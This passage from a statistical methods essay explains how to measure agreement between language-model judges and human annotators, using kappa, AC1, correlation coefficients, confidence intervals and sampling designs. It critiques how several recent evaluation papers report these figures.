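| Clinical judge and first annotator | 91.4% | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Invented judge, half supported | 80% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Invented judge, 95% supported | 89% | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 and people | 96.2% | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| gpt-5 and people | 93.8% | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Always YES and people | 93.8% | 0 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
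| Two people guessing | 82% | 0 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

The choice of coefficient hardly matters on the clinical sample, where the labels are split fairly evenly. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) found the same in a blind check of 100 items. People had split those items 38 to 62, and kappa and AC1 were both 0.94.

On the skewed samples, PABAK and AC1 do not reveal the most important failure, because both give gpt-5 about the same score as a program that always prints YES. AC1 is 0.934 for gpt-5 and 0.935 for the program. Two people who answered without reading anything would have an AC1 of 0.78.

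The reason is AC1's coin-toss model, which assumes that a rater is equally accurate on both kinds of item, because a coin is right half the time on either. gpt-5 correctly labeled 99% of the YES cases but 12.5% of the others, and a judge that misses the rare class will always violate this assumption. Under AC1, a shortage of "no" labels implies that the raters were seldom unsure, but a judge that passes everything out of habit would also give few "no" labels.

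The case for AC1 is stronger when skewed labels come from competent raters, because a handful of disagreements then does not bring its score close to zero. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations by Konstantinidis and colleagues in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. The paper also reports Vach and Gerke's objection that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model rather than repairing an estimate of the same quantity. AC1's chance-agreement term, 2p(1 − p), is in fact the rate at which two independent raters would disagree if each chose the class with probability p. As one label becomes more common, this rate falls and AC1 tends to rise, while kappa tends to fall.

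Current papers often use alternatives such as AC1 to explain away a low kappa. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, kappa was 0.000 on some tasks because one of the two annotators gave every item the most common label. The paper describes kappa as heavily deflated and relies on AC1 as evidence of strong reliability. The annotator may well have been right each time, but identical labels are not evidence that they would have noticed an exception.

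*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) omits kappa and reports PABAK and AC1. On 100 pairs of answers that differed only slightly in quality, two annotators had an AC1 of 0.958, but both preferred the better answer in only one pair. The high AC1 is adequate for the paper's purpose of showing that people rarely see a clear difference in such pairs, but it would be poor evidence that the annotators could identify the pairs that do have a clear difference.

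### Where "almost perfect" comes from

Many papers translate kappa into a word. Most of the words come from J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who published a scale in 1977. The statistician Douglas Altman adapted it in 1991:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 to 0.20 | Slight | Poor |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | Good |
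| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect | Very good |

Landis and Koch acknowledged that their divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, but recommended them as a useful guide. They did not derive the boundaries from data on what happens when people rely on labels of a given quality. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a text for medical researchers that compares the two scales, prefers Altman's because Landis and Koch's "almost perfect" sounds too good to be true. *AdversaBench* (2026), which uses several judges to test models against hostile prompts, calls values from 0.6 to 0.8 "moderate", while Landis and Koch call them "substantial".

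Researchers still use the scale to rate judges. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), on the evaluation of AI agents, reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 between a judge and a human rater and calls this almost perfect agreement. However, the researchers counted every case they considered ambiguous as agreeing with the judge, which can only raise the figures, and the label "almost perfect" does not reflect this.

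No fixed threshold can work for every task, because kappa depends on the number of labels and the base rate as well as the quality of the raters. Suppose two raters are each right 85% of the time, all labels are equally common, and errors are spread evenly over the wrong labels. Their kappa is 0.49 with two labels, 0.60 with three and 0.66 with five. The invented judge is "moderate" on the balanced sample and "fair" on the other, where the base rate is different. Applying the same words to its AC1 of 0.87 would make it "almost perfect". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against this use because AC1 and kappa values are not comparable.

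*Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal conversations, treats a PABAK of at least 0.70 as strong agreement between the judge and people. With two labels, this threshold corresponds to 85% exact agreement, so even a program that always gives the same label meets it whenever people gave that label to at least 85% of the sample. The program that always prints YES, for example, has a PABAK of 0.88.

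Setting a threshold before seeing the results at least prevents researchers from choosing a flattering one afterwards. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) set minimum values of 0.80 and 0.667 in advance for agreement among its experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but allows for several raters. The experts reached only 0.53 and 0.49, so the researchers declined to call either of their judges adequate. The two judges' kappas with an expert averaged 0.59 and 0.55, while the kappa between two experts averaged 0.48. All three averages count as moderate on the usual scale, but comparing them is more informative, because the judges agreed with the experts at least as well as the experts agreed with each other.

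The same kappa can be high enough for one use of the judge and too low for another, so any requirement should be based on the decision that depends on the judge. If a system automatically deletes the claims that the judge rejects, most rejections must be correct, whereas if it sends them to a person for review, the main requirement is that few bad claims slip through.

### Exact match and kappa on MT-Bench

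In the largest recent comparison of exact agreement and kappa, Norman and colleagues tested 21 language-model judges. One of their benchmarks, MT-Bench, has 2,391 comparisons in which people chose the better of two chatbot answers or declared a tie. The judges' exact agreement with people ranged from 78.8% to 85.1%, but their kappas ranged only from 0.376 to 0.511. On a 100-point scale, each judge's kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points below its exact agreement. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and conclude that exact agreement greatly overstates how well judges can tell good answers from bad.

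Some gap is inevitable. Subtracting kappa from exact agreement gives

p_o − κ = (1 − p_o) × p_e / (1 − p_e),

which is positive whenever the raters disagree on anything and chance agreement is above zero. Norman and colleagues acknowledge that the gap follows from Cohen's formula. What needs explaining is its size, and the published explanation does not fit the formula.

The paper attributes the gap to three evenly balanced labels (A, B and tie) and a chance agreement of about 1/3. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an exact agreement of 0.849. With a chance agreement of 1/3, its kappa would be (0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.77, not the reported 0.511. A kappa of 0.511 would require a chance agreement of 0.69, about twice the stated value.

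The most likely reason is that the two figures cover different items. When Norman and colleagues compute exact agreement, they leave out every comparison that people called a tie, but their description of kappa refers to all three labels and the full set of human judgements. If so, the judges' failures to recognise ties lower kappa but do not affect exact agreement.

A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose people called 15% of the comparisons ties, while the judge called none and chose A and B equally often. Exact agreement without ties is still 0.849. Over all items, agreement is 0.85 × 0.849 = 0.72 and chance agreement is 0.425, so kappa is 0.52, close to the reported value. If both statistics had excluded ties, with A and B equally common, kappa would have been 0.70, and the gap between agreement and kappa would have been 15 points instead of 34. The paper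 does not give the share of ties, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from dropping ties and how much from correcting for chance.

Balanced labels generally lower chance agreement and so narrow the gap, although the paper states the opposite. When two raters use the labels at the same rates, chance agreement is lowest if all the labels are equally common. In the formula above, the multiplier p_e / (1 − p_e) is 0.5 for three balanced labels, 1 for two balanced labels, and 9 when chance agreement is 0.9. The average gap is smallest on RewardBench, at about 10 points, mainly because most of the judges were right more than 90% of the time, so there were few disagreements to multiply. The paper links the small gap to imbalanced labels, but the researchers had randomised the positions on that benchmark to balance the labels.

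Despite these objections, kappa is still worth reporting beside exact agreement, provided that both are calculated on the same items. The case for making kappa the main figure is less convincing, because differences between kappas from MT-Bench and RewardBench reflect the number of labels and the treatment of ties as well as how well the judges performed.

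## Pearson correlation

Many judges return a number, such as the share of an answer's claims that the sources support, instead of a label. Human scores and a judge's scores seldom match exactly, so researchers usually report the Pearson correlation, r. It measures how closely the points follow a straight line when the human scores are plotted against the judge's. It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 if there is no linear trend.

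To calculate r, subtract the human average from each human score and the judge's average from each of the judge's scores. For each item, multiply the two differences. The product is positive when both scores are above average or both are below. Then add up the products and divide by a figure that reflects how much each set of scores varies:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x is the human score, y is the judge's score, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages.

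The Pearson correlation for the 70 clinical pairs labelled by Zhang and colleagues can be calculated by scoring full support as 2, partial support as 1 and neither as 0. The first annotator's average is 96/70 = 1.37 and the judge's is 90/70 = 1.29. The products of their deviations from these averages sum to 30.57, and the squared deviations sum to 32.34 for the annotator and 34.29 for the judge, so r = 30.57 / √(32.34 × 34.29) = 0.918. The second annotator correlates with the judge at 0.850 and with the first annotator at 0.860.

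### A perfect correlation with every score wrong

Suppose a person scores five answers for the share of their claims that the sources support. One invented judge adds 0.2 to every human score, and another halves every score:

| Answer | Human | Judge that adds 0.2 | Judge that halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
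| 5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| **Average** | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| **r with human** | | 1 | 1 |

Both judges correlate perfectly with the person, although the first gets every score wrong and reports 60% support where the person found 40%. Pearson correlation subtracts each rater's average, which removes any constant shift, and divides by the variation, which removes any rescaling. *Ten quick tips for getting the most scientific value* gives the example of Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures, which correlate perfectly although the numbers differ.

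A shift like this could matter a great deal in *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an audit of AI search engines and deep research agents. Its judge rates how confident each answer to a debate question sounds, from 1 to 5. An answer counts as overconfident only if it presents one side of the debate and scores a 5. Two annotators rated 100 answers, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.72 with the judge's. If people's ratings ran from 2 to 5 and a judge rated every answer one point lower, its correlation with them would be 1, but no answer would score a 5, so none would count as overconfident.

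### Lin's concordance coefficient

In 1989 the statistician Lawrence Lin proposed a coefficient that does penalise shifts and rescaling. A perfect score requires the points to lie on one particular line, which *A methodological framework for assessing agreement between cost-effectiveness outcomes* describes as the 45-degree line through the origin, where the two scores are equal. The formula is

ρ_c = 2s_xy / (s_x² + s_y² + (x̄ − ȳ)²)

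where s_x² and s_y² are the variances of the two sets of scores (the average squared distance from their own mean) and s_xy is their covariance (the average of the products used for r). The last term grows with the gap between the averages. For the judge that adds 0.2, both variances and the covariance are 0.08, so concordance is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04) = 0.80. For the judge that halves every score it is 0.57.

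When the labels are equally spaced numbers, Lin's coefficient equals quadratic-weighted kappa. The average squared difference between the raters' scores is s_x² + s_y² − 2s_xy + (x̄ − ȳ)². If the scores were unrelated, as chance agreement assumes, the covariance s_xy would be zero and the average would be s_x² + s_y² + (x̄ − ȳ)². Quadratic kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the first average to the second, which simplifies to Lin's formula. On the clinical table both coefficients are 0.911. *Fixed-Effects Modeling of Cohen's Weighted Kappa for Bivariate Multinomial Data* (Yang and Chinchilli, 2011) notes this identity and a similar one for linear weights.

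Concordance cannot exceed a positive r, and the two are equal only when the raters have the same mean and variance. *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales* (de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues, 2021) gives a real example of such a gap, in which two observers rated one teacher on 35 points using a four-step scale. On about 20% of the points, the first observer gave the top rating and the second gave the one below. Pearson's r was 0.83, quadratic kappa 0.77 and plain kappa 0.61.

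However, Lin's coefficient measures a shift relative to the spread of the scores, so a shift that matters in practice may hardly affect it. If the five human scores had run from 0.5 to 0.7 in equal steps, the judge that adds 0.2 would have had a concordance of 0.20 instead of 0.80, with the same errors. In the clinical sample, with half credit for partial support, the support score is 68.6% from the first annotator's labels and 64.3% from the judge's. This 4.3-point gap lowers the coefficient by less than 0.01. A study that plans to publish support scores should therefore also report the two averages.

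### Rankings and rates

Correlation is a sensible choice when only the order of the scores matters, as when a developer wants to pick the best of several drafts or the system that cites better. A judge that scores everything too low by the same amount still gets the order right. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (Capozzi and Helbing, 2026) used a judge to compare seven versions of a question-answering system for Swiss company records. A human audit of 40 judgements gave a Pearson correlation of 0.721 and a quadratic kappa of 0.702. The paper treats the judge's scores as comparative indicators only, and the gap in its main comparison, an average correctness of 0.83 against 0.26 for the best simple search method, is wide enough that a constant error would not change the result.

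Correlation is much less useful when the published result is a rate. Venkit and colleagues had GPT-5 decide whether each source a system listed supported each statement in its answer. They ran about 80,000 of these checks and used them to report rates such as the share of statements from Perplexity's deep research mode that had no support from its listed sources, which was 97.5%. To test the judge, two annotators did 100 of the checks by hand, and the correlation between their decisions and GPT-5's was 0.62.

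With yes-or-no labels, an r of 0.62 is compatible with very different rates. Here are three invented judges, each reading 100 pairs of which a person found 50 supported:

| | Balanced judge | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported pairs passed | 40 of 50 | 28 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Unsupported pairs passed | 9 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| Support rate reported | 49% | 28% | 72% |
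| r with the person | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Kappa with the person | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

All three judges have the same correlation, but only the balanced judge's rate is close to the person's 50%. Their kappas are also nearly the same. Venkit and colleagues describe their correlation of 0.62 as moderate agreement and acknowledge that relying on a language model limits their audit. The correlation does not show whether their rates of unsupported statements are too high or too low.

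### The spread of the sample

A judge's correlation with people depends on how varied the sample is. Suppose each of the judge's scores equals the human score plus a random error that is unrelated to it. Then

r = s / √(s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of the human scores and e is that of the errors. With e = 0.15, r is 0.86 on a varied set of answers with s = 0.25, but only 0.55 on a more uniform set with s = 0.10. The judge's errors are the same size in both.

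The clinical table is similar. The judge matched the first annotator on all 8 pairs that the annotator labelled "neither". Because these pairs were also far from the average, leaving them out lowers r from 0.92 to 0.85. With the mix of verdicts found in all 7,049 claims, r would be about 0.90 if the annotator responded to each verdict as they did here.

The effect may also explain a puzzle in Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*. They tested 450 configurations of systems that retrieve documents before answering. GPT-5.1 split each answer into claims and scored the share that the retrieved text supports, a measure that the paper calls faithfulness. Two experts scored 50 answers on the same scale from 0 to 1, without seeing each other's scores or the judge's:

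| | The two experts | First expert and judge | Second expert and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Kendall | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Difference in average score | 0.044 | 0.019 | 0.063 |

The judge's average of 0.764 was slightly higher than the experts' averages of 0.745 and 0.701, but it was closer to the first expert's average than the second expert's was. Despite the correlation of 0.83, the judge was within 0.1 of the first expert on only 54% of the answers, while the experts were within 0.1 of each other on 80%.

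Levy and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 score 80 answers that GPT-5.1 had scored. The two models' scores were within 0.1 of each other on 66% of these answers, a higher rate than for GPT-5.1 and the first expert. But the models' Kendall correlation was lower, at 0.38 compared with 0.46 for GPT-5.1 and the expert. This is likely because both models' scores averaged near 0.87, so many were probably bunched near the top of the scale, where small differences can easily change the order.

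### Scoring labels as numbers

Scoring full, partial and no support as 2, 1 and 0 assumes that the step from none to partial is as large as the step from partial to full. The label definitions don't imply this. A partially supported claim may lack support for only one date, or it may have support for only one detail out of five.

The score assigned to partial support has little effect on r in the clinical table. If full support scores 1 and none scores 0, r is 0.89 when partial support scores 0, 0.92 when it scores 0.5, and 0.88 when it scores 1. The values are close because the judge and the first annotator disagreed on few items, and never by more than one step. They could vary more in a sample with many disagreements between full and partial support, or between partial support and none.

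Spearman's correlation is Pearson's formula applied to the ranks of the scores. It measures whether one score rises with the other, along a straight line or a curve. But tied items share an average rank, so with only three labels, the number of pairs with each label determines the spacing between labels. The first annotator's 8 "neither" pairs share rank 4.5, the 28 partial ones rank 22.5 and the 34 full ones rank 53.5. The step from partial to full is 31 and the step from none to partial is 18, because the sample contains fewer "neither" pairs than full ones. Spearman's correlation on this table is 0.914.

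Kendall's correlation uses only the order. It takes every possible pair of items and counts how often the two raters put them in the same order and how often in opposite orders. The version called tau-b, which allows for ties, is

τ_b = (same order − opposite order) / √(pairs untied for x × pairs untied for y)

The 70 clinical items form 2,415 pairs. The first annotator and the judge put 1,328 of these in the same order and none in opposite orders. The annotator gave different labels to the two items in 1,448 pairs and the judge did so in 1,500, so tau-b is 1,328 / √(1,448 × 1,500) = 0.901. Tau-b is below 1 only because one rater sometimes gave different labels to two items that the other labeled the same.

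Kendall's correlation is often much lower than the other coefficients. de Raadt and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that Spearman's correlation is about 1.5 times Kendall's over most of the range. In the study by Levy and colleagues, a Pearson correlation of 0.83 corresponds to a Kendall correlation of 0.46. A threshold such as 0.80 therefore means something different for each coefficient. However, de Raadt and colleagues found in simulated and real ratings that Pearson, Spearman, Kendall and a fourth correlation led to the same conclusion about the raters in virtually all cases, so the choice among them usually matters less than the choice of what to correlate.

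### Claims, answers and systems

A correlation can compare scores for single claims, whole answers or whole systems, and the results may differ greatly for the same judge. Consider an invented judge that passes 70% of supported claims and 40% of unsupported ones. It reads 1,000 claims from each of five systems:

| System | Supported, by human labels | Passed by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 520 |
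| B | 500 | 550 |
| C | 600 | 580 |
| D | 700 | 610 |
| E | 800 | 640 |

Across all 5,000 claims, the judge matches the human labels only 66% of the time and r is 0.30, but across the five systems r is 1. For every 100 more supported claims a system has, the judge passes 30 more, so it ranks the systems correctly. In real data, random variation would move these counts a little. The judge's errors on individual claims average out, although it shrinks the 40-point gap between A and E to 12 points.

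This works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates for every system. Suppose system A writes in a style that leads the judge to pass 60% of its unsupported claims instead of 40%. The judge would then pass 640 of A's claims, as many as it passes for E, the best system. The correlation across systems would fall from 1 to 0.24, while the correlation across claims would fall only from 0.30 to 0.24. A validation sample that pools claims from all the systems could easily miss this.

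The clinical study compares two language-model judges with each other, not with people. Its main judge, deepseek-v4-flash, and a second judge, grok-4.3, graded the same claims from 14 models. Their kappa on single claims ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, depending on which model wrote the claims. But when each model is scored by its share of fully supported claims, the correlation between the two judges across the 14 models is 0.98. The judges ordered only 5 of the 91 pairs of models differently, for a Kendall correlation of 0.89. The TREC study also compares results for single claims with results for whole systems.

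Yet grok-4.3 gave every model a lower share than deepseek-v4-flash did, by 5 to 20 points, so Lin's concordance across the models is only 0.76. Because this gap varied by model, the judges also differ on the distance between models. For example, gemini-3.8-flash beats claude-haiku-4.5 by 29 points in deepseek-v4-flash's scores but by 15 in grok-4.3's. The two judges agree well on which model is better but not on how much better it is. They could also share errors that only human labels would reveal.

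Good correlation on single answers does not guarantee a good ranking of systems, particularly when the systems are close. In Levy and colleagues' study, the judge's scores for single answers had a correlation of 0.83 with an expert's. However, they say their 50 human-scored answers cannot validate the ranking of 122 configurations, since that is fewer than one answer for every two configurations. They also had two language models compare answers from 12 configurations side by side, choosing mostly pairs with similar scores from the original judge. The resulting ranking had a Spearman correlation of −0.36 with the original judge's. This suggests that the order of closely matched configurations depends on how the judge is asked to evaluate them, but it is not strong evidence that the original ranking was backwards, because 79% of the comparisons ended in ties.

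These differences in unit also make published correlations hard to compare. The 0.62 in *DeepTRACE* is for single yes-or-no checks, while the 0.83 in the study by Levy and colleagues is for scores averaged over each answer's claims. Averaging tends to raise a correlation by cancelling some of the errors, so the second judge may be no better at assessing a single claim.

### Adding a kappa test

Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, argue that correlation alone is not enough to approve a judge. They tested 54 language models as judges on 1,994 answers. Three people had scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing it with a reference answer. To pass the first test, a judge needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average of the three human scores, and 36 judges passed.

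Han and colleagues next averaged each judge's kappa with the three annotators and compared it with the annotators' average kappa with one another, 0.801. A judge passed if its average was no more than one standard deviation below the human average, with the standard deviation calculated from the three pairs of annotators. Of the 36 judges, 27 passed. Han and colleagues call 23 of these "human-like" and the other 4, which agreed with people unusually well, "super-consistent". They leave open whether those 4 judges were more reliable than people or had missed legitimate grounds for disagreement.

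The paper justifies the second test, on kappa, with a hypothetical judge that scores everything 0.3 too low and has an r of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. The concern is mathematically valid, but none of the 36 judges that passed the first test fit this pattern. The lowest correlation among the 27 approved judges was 0.826, and the highest among the 9 that failed on kappa was 0.823. Requiring a correlation of at least 0.825 would have selected the same 27 judges without a kappa test.

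Pearson's r and quadratic kappa differ more among the lower-ranked judges. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and nemotron-mini-4b-instruct both had correlations of about 0.67, but their kappas were 0.53 and 0.62. Large constant shifts in scores were evidently rare among the better judges. De Raadt and colleagues found that r and quadratic kappa are generally close when raters have similar averages and variances.

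It is uncertain whether the same would hold for citation judges. Comparing an answer with a reference answer is a different task from searching a source for evidence. A citation judge can also be consistently strict, as the clinical judge was with the first annotator, and still have an r of 0.92.

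## What a small sample can establish

Agreement, kappa and correlation from a validation sample are estimates. Another 70 claims from the same clinical study, read by the same people, would have given somewhat different figures. A confidence interval shows how different they might be. The usual choice is a 95% interval, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples.

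### An interval for each statistic

For a share such as exact agreement, the textbook interval is the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). This works badly near 100%. The first clinical annotator confirmed all 30 of the judge's verdicts of full support, and the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as if 30 claims had settled the matter. The statistician Edwin Wilson proposed a better interval in 1927:

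[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of pairs and z is 1.96. For the 64 matches in 70 pairs, the numerator is 0.942 ± 0.071 and the denominator is 1.055, so the interval runs from 82.5% to 96.0%. For the 30 confirmed verdicts, it runs from 89% to 100%.

Kappa rescales exact agreement, so its standard error is approximately that of exact agreement divided by 1 − p_e:

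√(0.914 × 0.086 / 70) / 0.604 = 0.055

The interval is 0.858 ± 1.96 × 0.055, or about 0.75 to 0.97. The shortcut treats chance agreement as known, but the full large-sample formula gives almost the same result on this table. The 70 pairs therefore rule out a kappa of 0.6 but not 0.8.

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, also report a kappa of 0.858, from a larger sample. They graded 761,495 citations from ten AI search systems with gpt-4o-mini and compared its verdicts on 200 of them with the majority label of three annotators. Their published interval is 0.789 to 0.914, a little over half as wide as the clinical one. An interval's width shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many labels.

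A correlation needs an extra step because its sampling distribution is lopsided when r is near 1. Ronald Fisher's method converts r to a scale on which the errors are nearly symmetrical, builds the interval there and converts it back. Capozzi and Helbing report r = 0.721 from 40 human-checked judgements of answer correctness:

1. Convert r: ½ ln[(1 + 0.721) / (1 − 0.721)] = 0.910.
2. The standard error is 1/√(n − 3) = 1/√37 = 0.164.
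3. The limits are 0.910 ± 1.96 × 0.164, or 0.588 and 1.232.
4. Converted back to correlations, these are 0.53 and 0.84.

The method assumes both sets of scores are roughly bell-shaped. Scores between 0 and 1 often bunch at the ends, so the result is approximate. *DeepTRACE* reports a correlation of 0.62 from 100 checks, for which the same method gives an interval of 0.48 to 0.73.

The n in Fisher's formula is the number of points in the correlation, regardless of how many citations each point summarizes. Patel and colleagues compared three language-model judges by correlating the scores that each gave to the same five systems. Many of the correlations exceeded 0.9, but with five points an r of 0.9 has an interval from 0.09 to 0.99. The lowest correlations were just above 0.41, which Patel and colleagues considered large enough to suggest that the discrepancies are not severe. Five systems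 are too few to support that interpretation, since the interval for 0.41 runs from −0.74 to 0.95.

The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, can produce a confidence interval for nearly any statistic, including weighted kappa and Kendall's correlation. A program draws 70 pairs at random from the 70 labelled ones, with replacement, so some pairs appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the statistic and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. The program should draw pairs the same way the researchers drew the original sample. If they took 30, 30 and 10 pairs from three verdict categories, it should redraw the same number from each category.

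The bootstrap can't measure the uncertainty in a judge's miss rate if the judge missed no bad citations in the sample. Every resample also contains no misses, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

### The number of unsupported claims

Suppose a judge misses a share m of unsupported claims. The probability that it catches all n such claims in a sample is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for m gives about 3/n, the highest miss rate that remains plausible if the judge catches all n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

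The clinical judge matched the first annotator on all 8 pairs labelled "neither". A judge that misses 31% of such pairs would still have a 5% chance of matching all 8. The other 62 of the 70 pairs contain no information about how the judge treats claims without support.

| Unsupported pairs, none missed | Miss rate could be as high as | Random pairs needed if 5% are unsupported | Random pairs needed if 2% are unsupported |
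|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 160 | 400 |
| 20 | 14% | 400 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 6,000 | 15,000 |

If 2% of the claims are unsupported, a random sample of 200 pairs will contain only about 4 unsupported claims. A judge that catches all 4 could still miss half of the unsupported claims outside the sample.

Few research groups can pay for thousands of labels, so many take a fixed number of claims with each of the judge's verdicts, as Zhang and colleagues did. Annotators then find more claims that their citations don't support per hour of work, but this sampling changes what researchers can conclude from the sample.

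### An audit that sampled by verdict

*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a search system that answers questions from YouTube videos. The study collected 11,943 claims, each citing one video, on medicine, economics and general knowledge. Three judges compared each claim with the video's transcript, title, description and upload date. The judges found that between 3.7% and 18.7% of the claims lacked support, depending on the judge and the topic.

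Two annotators first labelled the same 49 claims and agreed on 43 of them, or 87.8%. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello considered this enough to let each annotator work alone from then on, although the Wilson interval for the agreement rate is 76% to 94%. One annotator labelled 53 more claims, for a total of 102. The other labelled a separate set of 101. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had rejected about half the claims in each set.

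| Exact agreement on | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 102 claims | 90.2% | 82.4% | 80.4% |
| The 101 claims | 95.0% | 94.1% | 90.1% |

GPT-5.2 scores 12 points higher on one set than on the other. The 95% interval for the difference is about 3 to 20 points, so chance in the choice of claims could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. The annotators labelled different claims, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the annotators and how much from the claims. Either way, an interval calculated from one annotator's labels is too narrow a guide to how well the judge would agree with another annotator.

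In the set of 101, the annotator found 46 unsupported claims, and Gemini 3 Flash had rejected all of them. Its miss rate could still be as high as 6.3% by the formula above, or 7.7% by Wilson's two-sided interval.

Even those limits are valid only if the 46 claims are a random sample of the unsupported ones, and they are not. Gemini 3 Flash had rejected 51 of the 101 claims in the sample, but it rejected only about 5% of claims in normal use. The sample therefore has far fewer wrongly passed claims for each correctly rejected one than the full set does.

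In normal use, the judge rejects about 50 of every 1,000 claims. If the annotator would confirm these rejections at the same rate as in the sample (46 out of 51), about 45 of the rejected claims are unsupported. The annotator found no errors among the 50 passed claims in the sample, but an error rate of up to 5.8% is still plausible. At that rate, 55 of the 950 claims that the judge passes would be unsupported, more than the 45 it caught. The data are therefore compatible with a judge that misses over half of the unsupported claims.

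The 55% miss rate is an upper limit, and the real rate may be much lower. But even a fairly high rate could easily go unnoticed. If one passed claim in a hundred were unsupported, the judge would miss about 17% of all unsupported claims, yet a sample of 50 passed claims would show no error 60% of the time. Labelling 300 passed claims without finding an error would lower the limit to about 17%. Labelling time is best spent mostly on passed claims when the goal is to measure what a judge misses.

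The design also favours Gemini 3 Flash over the other two judges. The sample under-represents the unsupported claims that Gemini 3 Flash passes, but not the other judges' mistakes on claims that Gemini 3 Flash rejects.

### Which figures survive the sampling

When researchers sample claims by the judge's verdict, they can directly estimate how often people confirm each verdict. For example, the first clinical annotator confirmed 26 of 30 verdicts of partial support. Unlike exact agreement, kappa, sensitivity and specificity, these rates do not depend on how many claims with each verdict the researchers chose to label.

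Patel and colleagues instead sampled by the human label. To test their judge on which references a paper must cite, they asked each annotator to name at least six important references and at least six unimportant ones. Such a sample gives a direct estimate of how often the judge recognises each kind, but not of how often its verdicts are right in normal use.

Researchers can recover the other figures by weighting each verdict by its share of the full set. The clinical judge rated 3,902 claims as fully supported, 3,027 as partially supported and 120 as neither. A labelled pair with a verdict of full support therefore represents 3,902/30 = 130 claims, one with partial support represents 101, and one with "neither" represents 12. Multiplying the first annotator's table by these weights gives:

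| | Judge: full | Judge: partial | Judge: neither | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Annotator: full** | 3,902 | 404 | 0 | 4,306 |
| **Annotator: partial** | 0 | 2,623 | 24 | 2,647 |
| **Annotator: neither** | 0 | 0 | 96 | 96 |
| **Column total** | 3,902 | 3,027 | 120 | 7,049 |

Exact agreement is now 6,621/7,049 = 93.9%. The new totals give a chance agreement of 0.50, so kappa is (0.939 − 0.500) / (1 − 0.500) = 0.88. The change from 0.858 is small because full and partial support are common in both mixes.

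Weighting does not add information, however. The large cell at the top left is estimated from 30 pairs. By the rule of three, finding no errors in 30 pairs is consistent with an error rate near 10%, or about 370 wrong verdicts among the 3,902. An interval for the weighted kappa must be calculated from the original 70 pairs, not the 7,049 in the weighted table.

The weights make far more difference in the video audit, because rejections are rare in normal use. The next table shows what would have happened to the figures for Gemini 3 Flash if the annotator had rejected one or three of the 50 passed claims:

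| Passed claims that the annotator rejects | Kappa in the sample | Kappa in normal use | Miss rate in the sample | Miss rate in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 of 50 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 2% | 30% |
| 3 of 50 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 6% | 56% |

If three labels had been different, the sample kappa would barely change, but the kappa for normal use would fall from 0.95 to 0.56. The sample kappa looks stable because it gives passed claims about half the weight, although they make up 95% of the claims the judge evaluates in normal use.

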